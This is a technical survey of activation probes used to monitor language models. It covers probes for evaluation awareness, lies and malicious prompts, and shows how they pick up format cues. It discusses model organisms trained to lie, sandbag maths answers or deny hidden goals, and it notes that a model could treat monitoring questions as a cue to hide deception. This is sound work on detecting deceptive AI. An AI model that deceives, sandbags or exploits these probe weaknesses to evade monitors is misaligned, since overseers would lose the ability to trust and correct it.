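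Separating the concept from the format is easy for truth probes, since any statement fits any template. Deception researchers can also place true and false answers under the same system prompt. Other concepts require rewriting the prompts, which can introduce new confounds. Rewritten prompts may be longer than the originals, so researchers need to match their lengths. A language model that rewrites a question may also add an answer, which researchers need to remove before the test.

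### Benchmark questions and real requests

Evaluation awareness is a difficult case because tests tend to look different from ordinary use. Benchmarks contain multiple-choice questions and structured problems, while users write free-form messages. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) used a two-by-two design to test which of these differences a probe picks up in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

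The standard probe learned from the usual contrast between evaluation prompts and deployment prompts, meaning prompts from ordinary use. The evaluation prompts came from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and GSM8K (maths word problems). The deployment prompts were the opening messages of ShareGPT conversations between users and a chatbot. The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the chat messages. To remove length as a clue, Devbunova divided the benchmark prompts into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts per class.

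Devbunova created deployment prompts in benchmark format by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test. The evaluation prompts in casual format were the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. Devbunova then trained a second probe, the paired probe, on all four combinations of purpose (evaluation or deployment) and format (benchmark or casual).

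| Prompts | Source | Standard probe: called evaluation | Paired probe: called evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | MuTual, first line | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Deployment, casual format | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe followed the format in all four cells. These figures are for layer 24, but the standard probe's error on the rewritten messages was between 94.3% and 94.6% at every layer reported, so choosing a different layer would not have avoided the error.

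Devbunova also tested whether tone explained the result and found that it had little effect compared with layout. When DeepSeek rewrote the chat messages in formal academic prose but left them free-form, the standard probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. For messages with both a formal tone and a benchmark layout, the figure was 88–91%, slightly lower than with the layout alone.

Some multiple-choice rewrites included a filled-in "Answer:" field, and these leaked answers unexpectedly hid part of the format effect. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the rewrites as evaluation when the answers were left in, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed them.

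A multiple-choice question looks like a test, so a model might reasonably infer from the layout that someone is testing it, and a probe that detected this inference would also flag the rewritten messages. The 94.5% result shows that the probe's output depends on layout, but not whether the probe detects the layout itself or the model's inference from it.

### Did the paired probe learn the concept or the datasets?

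Devbunova concludes from the 7.2% that a probe can learn evaluation context once format no longer correlates with the label, but a probe that had learned only to recognise MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual could have produced the same results. The paired probe's test data were a random 20% of the pooled data, so they came from the same sources as its training data. Every casual evaluation prompt came from MuTual, and every deployment prompt, rewritten or not, came from ShareGPT.

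The earlier formula shows why balancing the formats doesn't rule this out. Suppose each cell has its own source, which adds a vector $s$ to the activations of its prompts. With $E$ and $D$ for evaluation and deployment, and $b$ and $c$ for benchmark and casual format, the difference of means is

$$2u+\tfrac12\big(s_{Eb}+s_{Ec}-s_{Db}-s_{Dc}\big)$$

The format vector $v$ is gone, but the source vectors remain. They would tend to average out if each cell drew on many unrelated datasets, but the casual evaluation cell draws on only one.

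The most suspicious result is that the paired probe classified 100% of the MuTual lines as evaluation. Each was the first line of a dialogue, without the question that made it a test item, so it offered little sign of an evaluation. The lines were also shorter than the other prompts, because Devbunova matched lengths only between the benchmark questions and the chat messages.

Devbunova tested both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing model safety that were outside the training pool. Both probes classified 0% of the prompts as evaluation. If the label means "written to test a model", the paired probe failed completely on these new sources. If it means "recognisable as a test", 0% may be closer to correct, because a harmful request can look like something a real user would send.

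*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reused Devbunova's prompts to test probes built from other data, so the probes could not have learned these particular sources. Across ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75, and the average over layers ranged from 0.46 to 0.60. The best-layer figures are optimistic because each was picked from dozens of layers. Some information about evaluation may carry over to new sources, but these scores are far below the paired probe's near-perfect separation. The comparison is indirect because the models differ.

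Nayan and colleagues also asked models directly whether each prompt came from an evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored an AUROC of 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts and 0.491 on the two-by-two data. The best model scored 0.622 on the two-by-two data.

A convincing test of the paired probe would train it on a different conversational benchmark instead of MuTual. It would also keep each ShareGPT message and its rewrite on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe could not succeed by matching content from its training data.

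### How other studies controlled for wording

Many studies score evaluation-awareness probes on the same 400 prompts, half of them multiple-choice questions about a model's situation and half real user requests. Noël found that the two halves could be separated from the text alone. A classifier using only how often each word appeared reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated a user request. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

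This classifier was trained on labels from the set, whereas the probes' directions came from other prompts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the probes rely on wording. It does show that a high score on this set is weak evidence that a probe detects anything other than wording.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. None of these checks tests for differences in vocabulary. The study also chose the best of 80 layers for each training dataset by AUROC on the 400 prompts, which could favour layers where the wording is easiest to separate.

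Noël also ran a check with shuffled labels. The published method takes pairs of prompts that differ in one answer letter and averages the differences between their activations. Noël flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging, which removes the meaning of the labels but keeps the rest of the procedure the same. The published score is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 across layers, so even a meaningless direction can score well above zero. Across four Qwen2.5 models and two prompt layouts, the shuffled directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published scores. A probe's score should therefore be compared with that of a shuffled direction scored under the same rules, rather than with an AUROC of 0.5.

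Rewriting prompts helps with this check only if it breaks the link between format and label. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on the original version of these prompts and tested it on altered versions of held-out prompts. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's own accuracy fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher. They took this as evidence that the model's internal distinction between evaluation and deployment had survived. But the alterations gave both classes the same added text, such as a request for JSON output or a notice that the assistant was undergoing testing. The multiple-choice questions remained multiple-choice, so a probe that had learned their format would have done just as well.

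Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, instead controlled the wording of the training data. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, differing only in words that signalled a real user or an evaluator. The probe distinguished questions in the honesty benchmark MASK from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models tested. But the test prompts still differed in topic, style and length, as they acknowledge. A direction found from matched pairs can overlap with a format difference by chance, and on an unmatched test set that overlap can raise the AUROC. Overlap in the opposite direction would lower it, which could explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

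All these studies also take their labels from the source of the prompt, which doesn't establish whether the model recognised a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, and labelled each prompt by whether the symbol appeared. The symbol did not simply follow layout, since the model used it on 99.7% of MMLU questions but on only 0.1% when the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation.

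Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. Four probes built from contrasting prompts, including one built from the 16 prompt pairs Heidari and colleagues used, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four datasets. The best of the ten probes tested, trained on examples of the model's reasoning, had a median of 0.661.

A probe's high score can come from a trivial clue in the prompt. The 16-pair probe scored 0.931 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and between 0.44 and 0.49 on the other three datasets. BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

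The low scores elsewhere are not conclusive evidence against the probes, because Donnelly and colleagues built them on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, whose activations may have changed. The symbol also captured only some kinds of recognition, appearing mainly on prompts that looked like exam questions and on only 5% of HarmBench prompts. This gives some support to the more generous reading of Devbunova's 0% on safety datasets.

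### Harmful phrasing without the harm

Probes for malicious requests have a similar weakness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples, but a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% on the same kind of data.

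To separate content from phrasing, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each request with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts is "benign". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy on original prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
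|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probe was only 20.6% accurate on cleaned prompts, so it called the other 79.4% malicious even though they were no longer harmful. Wang and colleagues attribute this to instructional patterns, the typical ways these datasets phrase a request. They also identified trigger words as a second surface pattern. The probes flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

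The experiment covers harmful and harmless content in the original phrasing, and harmless content in new phrasing. Wang and colleagues did not report results for harmful content paraphrased in the same way. Without them, the recovery in the last column is ambiguous, because a probe that classifies any unfamiliar phrasing as benign would also score close to 100% there.

Their tests on new datasets suggest that this may be happening. Probes trained on one collection of harmful requests flagged between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench requests and between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench requests. They classified 79–95% of ordinary instructions from a new benign dataset as harmless. But these accuracies use a fixed threshold, so a shift in scores could explain some of the missed requests.

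One limitation of the cleaning is that GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that resembled the original words, which produced odd sentences such as the one about bread. These sentences may have activations closer to those of the harmful originals than natural harmless requests would. Still, the models can recognise harm when asked directly, correctly classifying at least 96.5% of the original AdvBench and HarmBench requests.

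### Leaving out whole datasets

A two-by-two table tests only the format differences the researcher has thought of. To test for others as well, the researcher can train the probe on all the datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested probes on datasets left out of training, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary requests, after merging two closely related ones. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on a random split and 0.912 on left-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

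The average combines very different detection rates across datasets. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where malicious instructions arrive through an AI agent's tools, but only 42.8% of the requests in HarmBench. A probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of the InjecAgent attacks.

Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only benign prompts, so a probe could infer the label by recognising the dataset. A linear classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Single-label datasets were only part of the problem, because accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 percentage points on five datasets with a better mix of labels when the probe had not trained on them.

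Some of the drop in AUROC may come from shifted scores. AUROC can't be computed for a dataset with only one label, so Fomin pooled the scores of probes trained on different combinations of datasets. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC can fall even though each probe ranks well. A left-out dataset may also contain a new kind of attack, so the probe may fail because the content, rather than the format, is unfamiliar. The test measures how much a score depends on familiar datasets, but finding out why still requires a two-by-two design.

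*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and five kinds of probe, including some that combined information from many tokens. AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, so more elaborate probes did not solve the problem. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) applies the same test to probes that read a suffix after the prompt.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples and removing the directions that best identified the dataset. None improved the results by more than 0.7 percentage points. Removing the 16 most dataset-specific directions lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that some directions that identify a dataset also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious, so deleting them is not a safe way to correct a probe.

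### Results that should make a reader distrust a probe

- A classifier that sees only word counts, prompt length or the first word does about as well as the probe.
- The probe's answer changes when the same content moves into the other class's format.
- The probe's answer stays the same when the content changes class but the phrasing doesn't.
- Shuffling the labels that define the probe's direction barely lowers its score.
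- Performance drops sharply on datasets left out of training, or every dataset has a single label and nobody has left one out.
- A high average depends on one dataset, with scores near chance on the others.

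## Adding a fixed question or closing phrase before reading

Many of the failures described so far involve inputs that end differently, such as with a full stop in one format and a colon in another. One remedy is to add the same question or phrase to the end of every input, both when training the probe and when using it, and to read the activations there. If the added text names the concept, the model may also compute whether the concept is present in the input before it reaches the position where the probe reads.

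### Templates that name the concept

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, used templates of this kind to look for concepts such as truthfulness, morality and emotion. Their truthfulness template puts the text between "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following:" and "The amount of truthfulness is". They found that striking examples alone don't always produce a clear response in the activations, so they also used the template to ask about the concept.

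They usually read the last token, where the model is about to predict its answer, but they also tried the token that names the concept. On a task about how desirable different scenarios are, reading the word "happiness" gave high accuracy in the middle layers, and reading the last token gave high accuracy in the middle and later layers. In a model where information flows only forwards, reading the concept's token requires the prompt to mention the concept after the text, because an earlier mention can't reflect anything in the text.

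The method needed few labels or none. Zou and colleagues took the differences between the activations of pairs of examples, usually from 5 to 128 examples, and used the main direction of variation among those differences. The template therefore helped direct the method to the right concept, as labels do for a supervised probe. A more prominent feature can still determine the direction instead, as happened with "Banana" and "Shed".

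### The procedure

Later studies mostly keep the added text but train the probe on labelled examples. The steps are:

1. Choose the text. It can ask about the concept ("Did you respond truthfully?") or simply give every input the same ending.
2. Choose where it goes. Text before the input can change the activations inside it, while a suffix only adds new tokens to read.
3. Fix the details, including line breaks, chat markup and the role that speaks the added text. They must be identical in training and in use.
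4. Choose the reading position, either the last token before the model answers or the answer itself.
5. Wrap the labelled examples and train the probe on the activations at that position. A probe trained on bare statements is a poor substitute, because asking for a judgement rotates the truth direction.
6. Set the alarm threshold on harmless examples in the same wrapper.

Suppose a user asks a chat model where Paris is, and the model replies "The city of Paris is in France." The wrapper then adds the user turn "Did you respond truthfully?" and opens the assistant's next turn. A probe that reads the last token of this opening reads the same token whatever the reply was.

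Reading the answer token is different, because its activation contains a trace of the word itself. A probe can then score well just by telling "Yes" from "No". One way round this is to write the answer for the model, so that the word is the same every time. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) wrote "Yes." and "No." in turn and subtracted one probe score from the other:

$$c=s(\text{“Yes.”})-s(\text{“No.”})$$

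The probes give high scores to falsehoods. After a lie, "Yes." is another falsehood and "No." is a true admission, so $c$ should be positive after a lie and negative after an honest reply.

The subtraction also removes any part of the score that comes from the rest of the conversation. Suppose a falsehood adds 1 to the score, a true answer subtracts 1, and long conversations add 3 regardless of content. With "Yes.", an honest reply in a long conversation scores $3-1=2$ and a lie in a short one scores $0+1=1$, so the honest reply wrongly ranks above the lie. Subtracting the score with the other answer gives $2-4=-2$ for the honest reply and $1-(-1)=2$ for the lie. Subtracting the average activation of each format has a similar purpose, but subtracting the other answer's score works on a single new input. However, it cancels only the effects that both answers share, and it takes two readings.

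### A lie earlier in the conversation

A fixed ending should be most useful when the claim is far from the token being read. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tested this with 5,202 true and false statements on six topics, some of them negated. They put each statement into three short conversation formats that end with the assistant making the claim. They labeled every false statement a lie, whether or not a model would have produced it.

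For each format, they made three further versions. One added small talk after the statement, one added a key phrase asking the model to consider truth and lies in the conversation, and one added both. This gave 12 conversational datasets, which they ran through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They always tested probes on a topic left out of the training data, so the probes could not succeed by recognising the subject matter.

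| Training inputs | Test inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statements | Short conversations | Good transfer |
| Bare statements or short conversations | Long conversations | Poor transfer |
| Short conversations with the key phrase | Long conversations with the key phrase | Much better for all three formats |
| Short conversations with an unrelated phrase | Long conversations with the same phrase | Better than no phrase, worse than the key phrase |
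| Short conversations with the key phrase | Other short formats with the key phrase | Sometimes slightly worse than with no phrase |

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that small talk weakens the last token's attention to the lie and that the key phrase restores it. They inferred this from accuracy and did not measure attention. Attention to truth can't be the whole explanation, because an unrelated instruction to count the letters in the conversation also helped. Without a phrase, the probe is trained on activations at the end of a claim and tested on activations at the end of small talk. Any fixed phrase removes that mismatch, and a phrase about truth seems to help further.

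Their plots support this. They found the plane in which the activations of short conversations varied most and projected the activations of long conversations onto it. Without the phrase, the long conversations looked completely different from the short ones and occupied such a small area that the plot had to be magnified. With the phrase, both sets had a similar shape and size.

The slight loss among short formats makes sense if the last token was already a good place to read. When the assistant has just made the claim, extra text can only move the reading position further from it. The phrase still improved accuracy considerably when averaged over all test formats.

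These results come from activations with each format's average subtracted, so a single threshold might still not work for both short and long conversations, even with the key phrase. The claims were also simple and written in advance, so the experiment doesn't show how well the phrase would work on lies a model produces itself.

### Prompted probing on GPT-4o

Most monitors have to detect something other than false statements. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) added a description of the monitoring task to the input and probed the resulting activations, a method they named "prompted probing". They tested it on harassment, violence, wrong answers and sentiment, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

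The harassment and violence examples came from 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand. The wrong-answer examples came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4o. Five answers were sampled for each question, and a question was kept only if all five were right or all five were wrong. The sentiment examples were about 10,000 film reviews.

The experiments compared two ways to add the question to a passage. The first puts a request before the passage, such as "Please evaluate whether the following passage contains violence", and repeats the question afterwards. The second puts all the instructions after the passage. Both ask for "Yes" or "No", and the probe reads the last token before the answer. The first worked slightly better, but the suffix alone gave almost the same improvement, so the main results use it. A suffix also lets several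 questions share the processing of the passage, which reduces computation.

Prompted probes beat ordinary last-token probes, and the gap was largest with few training examples. We would expect this if the question brings the relevant information to the last token, since an ordinary probe has to separate that information from everything else represented there, which takes more labelled data. The best layer was about three quarters of the way through the model with or without the wrapper.

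Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and they tested whether probes transferred between chat conversations and other text. They ran both tests for harassment and for violence. In all four comparisons, prompted probes did at least as well on the unfamiliar data as ordinary probes with the same performance on familiar data. The advantage was clearer across languages than between chat and other text.

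However, the wrapper changes the input's format as well as adding a question. For an ordinary probe, Tillman and Mossing left chat conversations in their original markup and put other passages into a single user message. For a prompted probe, they first rewrote each conversation as plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", then put everything into one user message. This reformatting removes much of the difference between chat and non-chat inputs, even without the question. Applying the same reformatting without a question could separate the two effects. *Prompted to Discriminate* compares suffixes on open models in a more controlled way.

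### Training a probe on "Did you lie?"

In the Paris example, a model that has lied about the city may lie again when asked whether it lied. A probe that reads the model's answer has to work whether the model denies or admits the lie. *Did you lie?* describes a way to train such a probe.

The training conversations are about which country a famous city is in. A system prompt tells the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then keep denying it. Cooney, Africa and Irving kept only questions that the model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and trained the probe on the activation at "yes" or "no".

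| What the model did | Its answer to "Did you lie?" | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Answered honestly | No | Honest |
| Lied, then confessed | Yes | Lie |
| Lied, then denied it | No | Lie |

Because "no" occurs with both labels, the probe has to use something in the activations besides the word. But "yes" occurs only with lies, since the researchers discarded cases where an honest model confessed to lying. The probe is therefore never trained on false confessions and would probably classify one as a lie.

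For each model, the layer and the type of probe (difference of means, logistic regression or a small neural network) were chosen by a search on separate examples. The threshold was set so that 1% of replies to ordinary instructions, with the same question added, triggered an alarm.

The main test used trivia questions with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying, through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain its lie when challenged. Role-play makes the labels less certain, because a model playing a character may not represent the character's false statements as lies.

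Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest replies equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of lies caught}+\text{share of honest replies passed}}{2}$$

The tests covered 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and detection generally improved with model capability. The trend was less regular for the "Did you lie?" probe than for the other three detectors in the study. The probe's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.68 to 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

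They also replaced the question with "Were you being honest with that response?" and "Was the answer you just gave truthful?", training a new probe for each. In these versions, "yes" is a denial instead of a confession. The original wording had the highest median, but it wasn't best for every model:

| Model | Lie | Honest | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
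| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Judging by the medians, wording seems to matter little, but it made a difference of 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a wrapper should be tested on the model it will monitor. Every probe was trained and tested with its own question, so these figures don't measure the effect of changing the question after training.

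A probe that averaged over the tokens of the reply, with no question added, worked better on prompted lies than probing after the follow-up question. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.84. It was trained on different examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question, but it shows that good detection doesn't require a closing question.

### Models trained to lie

A system prompt that tells a model to lie remains in its context, where it can affect every later activation. To study lies that come from training, without such a prompt, Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a problem. Some assumed that the user was a woman or a man and denied making that assumption when asked. Others invented citations, or gave wrong answers to maths questions in English while denying that they were underperforming.

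A model that merely repeats a trained denial may not know it is false, so the researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hidden behaviour. In two of the families, they also checked that the behaviour extended to new situations. For example, a model trained to assume the user was a woman might choose feminine endings when translating the user's words into French.

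They trained new detectors on each organism, using its own activations, but performance still fell sharply. The medians for three of the detectors were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
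| Answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The prompted results here differ slightly from the medians over all models because they come from the same base models as the organisms. By balanced accuracy, the "Did you lie?" probe held up best. But its AUROC on trained lies was no higher than the reply probe's, so its advantage came from the threshold, not the ranking. A fixed question may make thresholds more stable, because the ordinary replies used to set the threshold end in the same question as the test conversations. The experiment did not test this explanation separately.

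The drop could have come from the subject of the lies rather than the fine-tuning. To check, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen3.5-27B a system prompt describing the hidden belief about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe then reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93. The probe could detect this kind of lie when a prompt produced it, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused the drop.

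A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this model because the researchers selected the lies by looking for evidence in that same reasoning.

More recent probes have done much better on trained lies. *Telling FIBS* reports a median AUROC of 0.94 without any follow-up question on versions of the same seven types of organism, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The new probe was a small neural network that combined six layers and every token of the last exchange, and it was trained on 163,016 conversations.

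The improvement therefore did not depend on a better wrapper. Simple probes trained on the same large dataset, each reading one layer at the last token, reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86 in the deeper layers, so part of the gain came from using more layers and tokens. The rest is harder to explain because the two studies used different questions and different honest examples.

The organisms' reasoning was also still in the context when the new probe read the denial, and the test included only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden goal, so some of the 0.94 may come from that text. When Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the reasoning and added "Did you respond truthfully?", the median was 0.91 across eight organisms, one of them new. This suggests that visible reasoning does not account for most of the result, although the two tests did not use exactly the same examples.

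### What a probe adds once the model has been asked

If the wrapper asks a yes-or-no question, the simplest monitor is the model's answer. It needs no labelled data. It can also rank inputs, by the difference between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In most language models, that difference is

$$\log P(\text{Yes})-\log P(\text{No})=(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})\cdot\tilde h$$

where $\tilde h$ is the last layer's activation after normalisation, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the output weights for the two words. The answer is therefore already a linear reading of the activations, along a direction fixed by the model's own training. A probe can read an earlier layer or choose another direction, and it helps only if the information it finds there is missing from the answer.

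Early evidence favoured reading the activations over asking the model. On TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues asked three LLaMA-2 chat models to describe how truthful each possible answer was, and used the probabilities of those descriptions to choose an answer. Average accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 56.8% to 60.7% for directions found with their template.

For GPT-4o, whether probes beat the model's yes-or-no answer depended on the task and the amount of labelled data. Tillman and Mossing found that the answer was a strong baseline for harassment and violence, and that probes needed enough examples to beat it. The unsupervised method from *Representation Engineering* never beat the answer, perhaps because GPT-4o's answers matched its internal representations better than the LLaMA-2 models' answers did. On SimpleQA, trained probes were far better than the yes-or-no answer at telling correct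 replies from wrong ones, so the activations evidently held information about the model's mistakes that the answer did not reflect.

Tillman and Mossing trained a second classifier on the prompted probe's score and the model's answer, but it did not do substantially better than the stronger of the two alone. In those tasks, the probe was more useful as a replacement for the answer than as an addition to it. They acknowledge that the model's answer may also be too weak a baseline, because they put little effort into wording the question and did not let the model reason first.

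Lies are the case where one would most expect a probe to help, since a dishonest model has a reason to give a false answer. But a model can deny lying every time and still assign a slightly higher probability to confessing after a lie. A fair comparison uses those probabilities and not just the written answers. *Telling FIBS* provides one, with these AUROCs:

| Test | Model's own answer | Probe with the same question |
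|---|---|---|
| Denials of a hidden goal, median of eight organisms | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Denials of assuming the user is a woman | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| Denials of favouring Anthropic researchers in feedback | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Denials of underperforming in maths | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The probe and the organism's own answer detected lies equally well overall, and each did better on some organisms. Neither would reliably flag lies. When allowed to wrongly flag 2% of honest replies, the probe caught 40% of the median organism's lies and the organism's own answer caught 39%.

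Probes did have some advantage over the models' own answers on political falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six models developed in China 90 sensitive questions, and another model graded the replies for truthfulness. With a follow-up question, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every model with 9 billion or more parameters. The Qwen models' own answers scored 0.70 to 0.96, though Kimi K3's reached 1.00. In the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the probes' AUROCs were only 0.61 to 0.80.

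Those political results cover clear cases, because the test kept only replies the grader rated fully truthful or maximally deceptive. For some models, the honest replies came from only a few questions, so topic differences could also have affected the scores.

Written answers can also produce false alarms. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about four of the hidden behaviours, which it had not been trained to have. Its answers were false confessions on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. A probe might correct such errors if its training data included false confessions, but the "Did you lie?" training set excludes them.

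Tillman and Mossing warn that a model might learn to treat the monitoring question as a signal to hide what it has done if its training rewards deception. A probe that reads only the original conversation gives the model no such signal.

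## Which part of the added text does the work

A closing question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" changes several things at once. It gives every conversation the same last token, may lead the model to revisit the earlier text, calls for a decision, and names the concept. A suffix can help without naming the concept, as the letter-counting instruction showed.

Anyone writing a wrapper needs to know which property of the added text matters, because monitors can all share one suffix if a constant ending is enough, but not if the suffix has to specify the concept. The answer also affects how to interpret a reading, since a question may cause the model to compute a judgement it would not otherwise have computed.

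### Four explanations and how to isolate them

The simplest explanation for why adding a question helps is that it keeps the reading position constant. Off-topic text of the same length also does this, but is unrelated to the task. If it helps as much as the question does, the improvement doesn't depend on the question's meaning.

A suffix may also make the model attend to the earlier text again. A researcher can isolate this effect with a suffix that tells the model to read the message carefully but asks nothing about it.

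When a prompt asks for a one-word decision, the model has to reduce the whole input to a single distinction, which suits a linear probe. A prompt can do this without mentioning the concept, for example by asking whether the text is long or short, or by asking the model to sort the input into class A or class B without explaining the classes.

Naming the concept specifies which distinction the model should draw. The effect of naming it is the difference in results between an instruction with real class names and the same instruction with meaningless ones.

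These comparisons are valid only if the effects of the ingredients add up. Each suffix also needs its own newly trained probe, since a probe reused from another prompt could do badly just because the concept's direction had rotated.

### Eight conditions on thirteen benchmarks

In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin ran this sequence of controls on probes that detect malicious prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The 13 benchmarks had up to 2,000 prompts each. Nine contained attacks, such as harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text the model processes). The other four contained only ordinary prompts.

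All the suffixes began with "CRITICAL REMINDER -" and were similar in length. The one that named the real classes was 29 tokens long and contained an instruction to start the reply with "Input is" followed by "malicious" or "benign". For each suffix, David and Fomin trained linear probes on late-layer activations at the last suffix token, leaving out one dataset at a time. They then used the probes to rank the attacks in the left-out dataset against a shared pool of benign prompts.

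The table gives the average change in AUROC compared with no suffix, in points of 0.01:

| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Make a decision, with no set answer format | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
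| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

On Llama, the off-topic fact and the instruction to read carefully had no effect on average, while the meaningless labels helped almost as much as the real ones. David and Fomin tested whether the two sets of labels were equivalent, meaning less than 2 points apart, and found equivalence on Llama and Gemma. They conclude that the gain in ranking comes from the format of a classification task, not from the criterion named in it. But 2 points is more than half of the gain on Llama, so the class names could still matter somewhat.

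The two unrelated criteria also complicate that conclusion. Both are framed as classification tasks, but on Llama classifying by grammar gained 2.0 points and classifying by length lost 1.6. The gap between them is as large as the gain from the A/B labels. Perhaps asking about length makes the model emphasize a feature unrelated to harm, while empty labels let it classify by whichever feature is most prominent. But the length suffix was among the best on Gemma, so this explanation cannot hold in general. Testing several wordings of each suffix would show how much of the difference comes from the exact wording.

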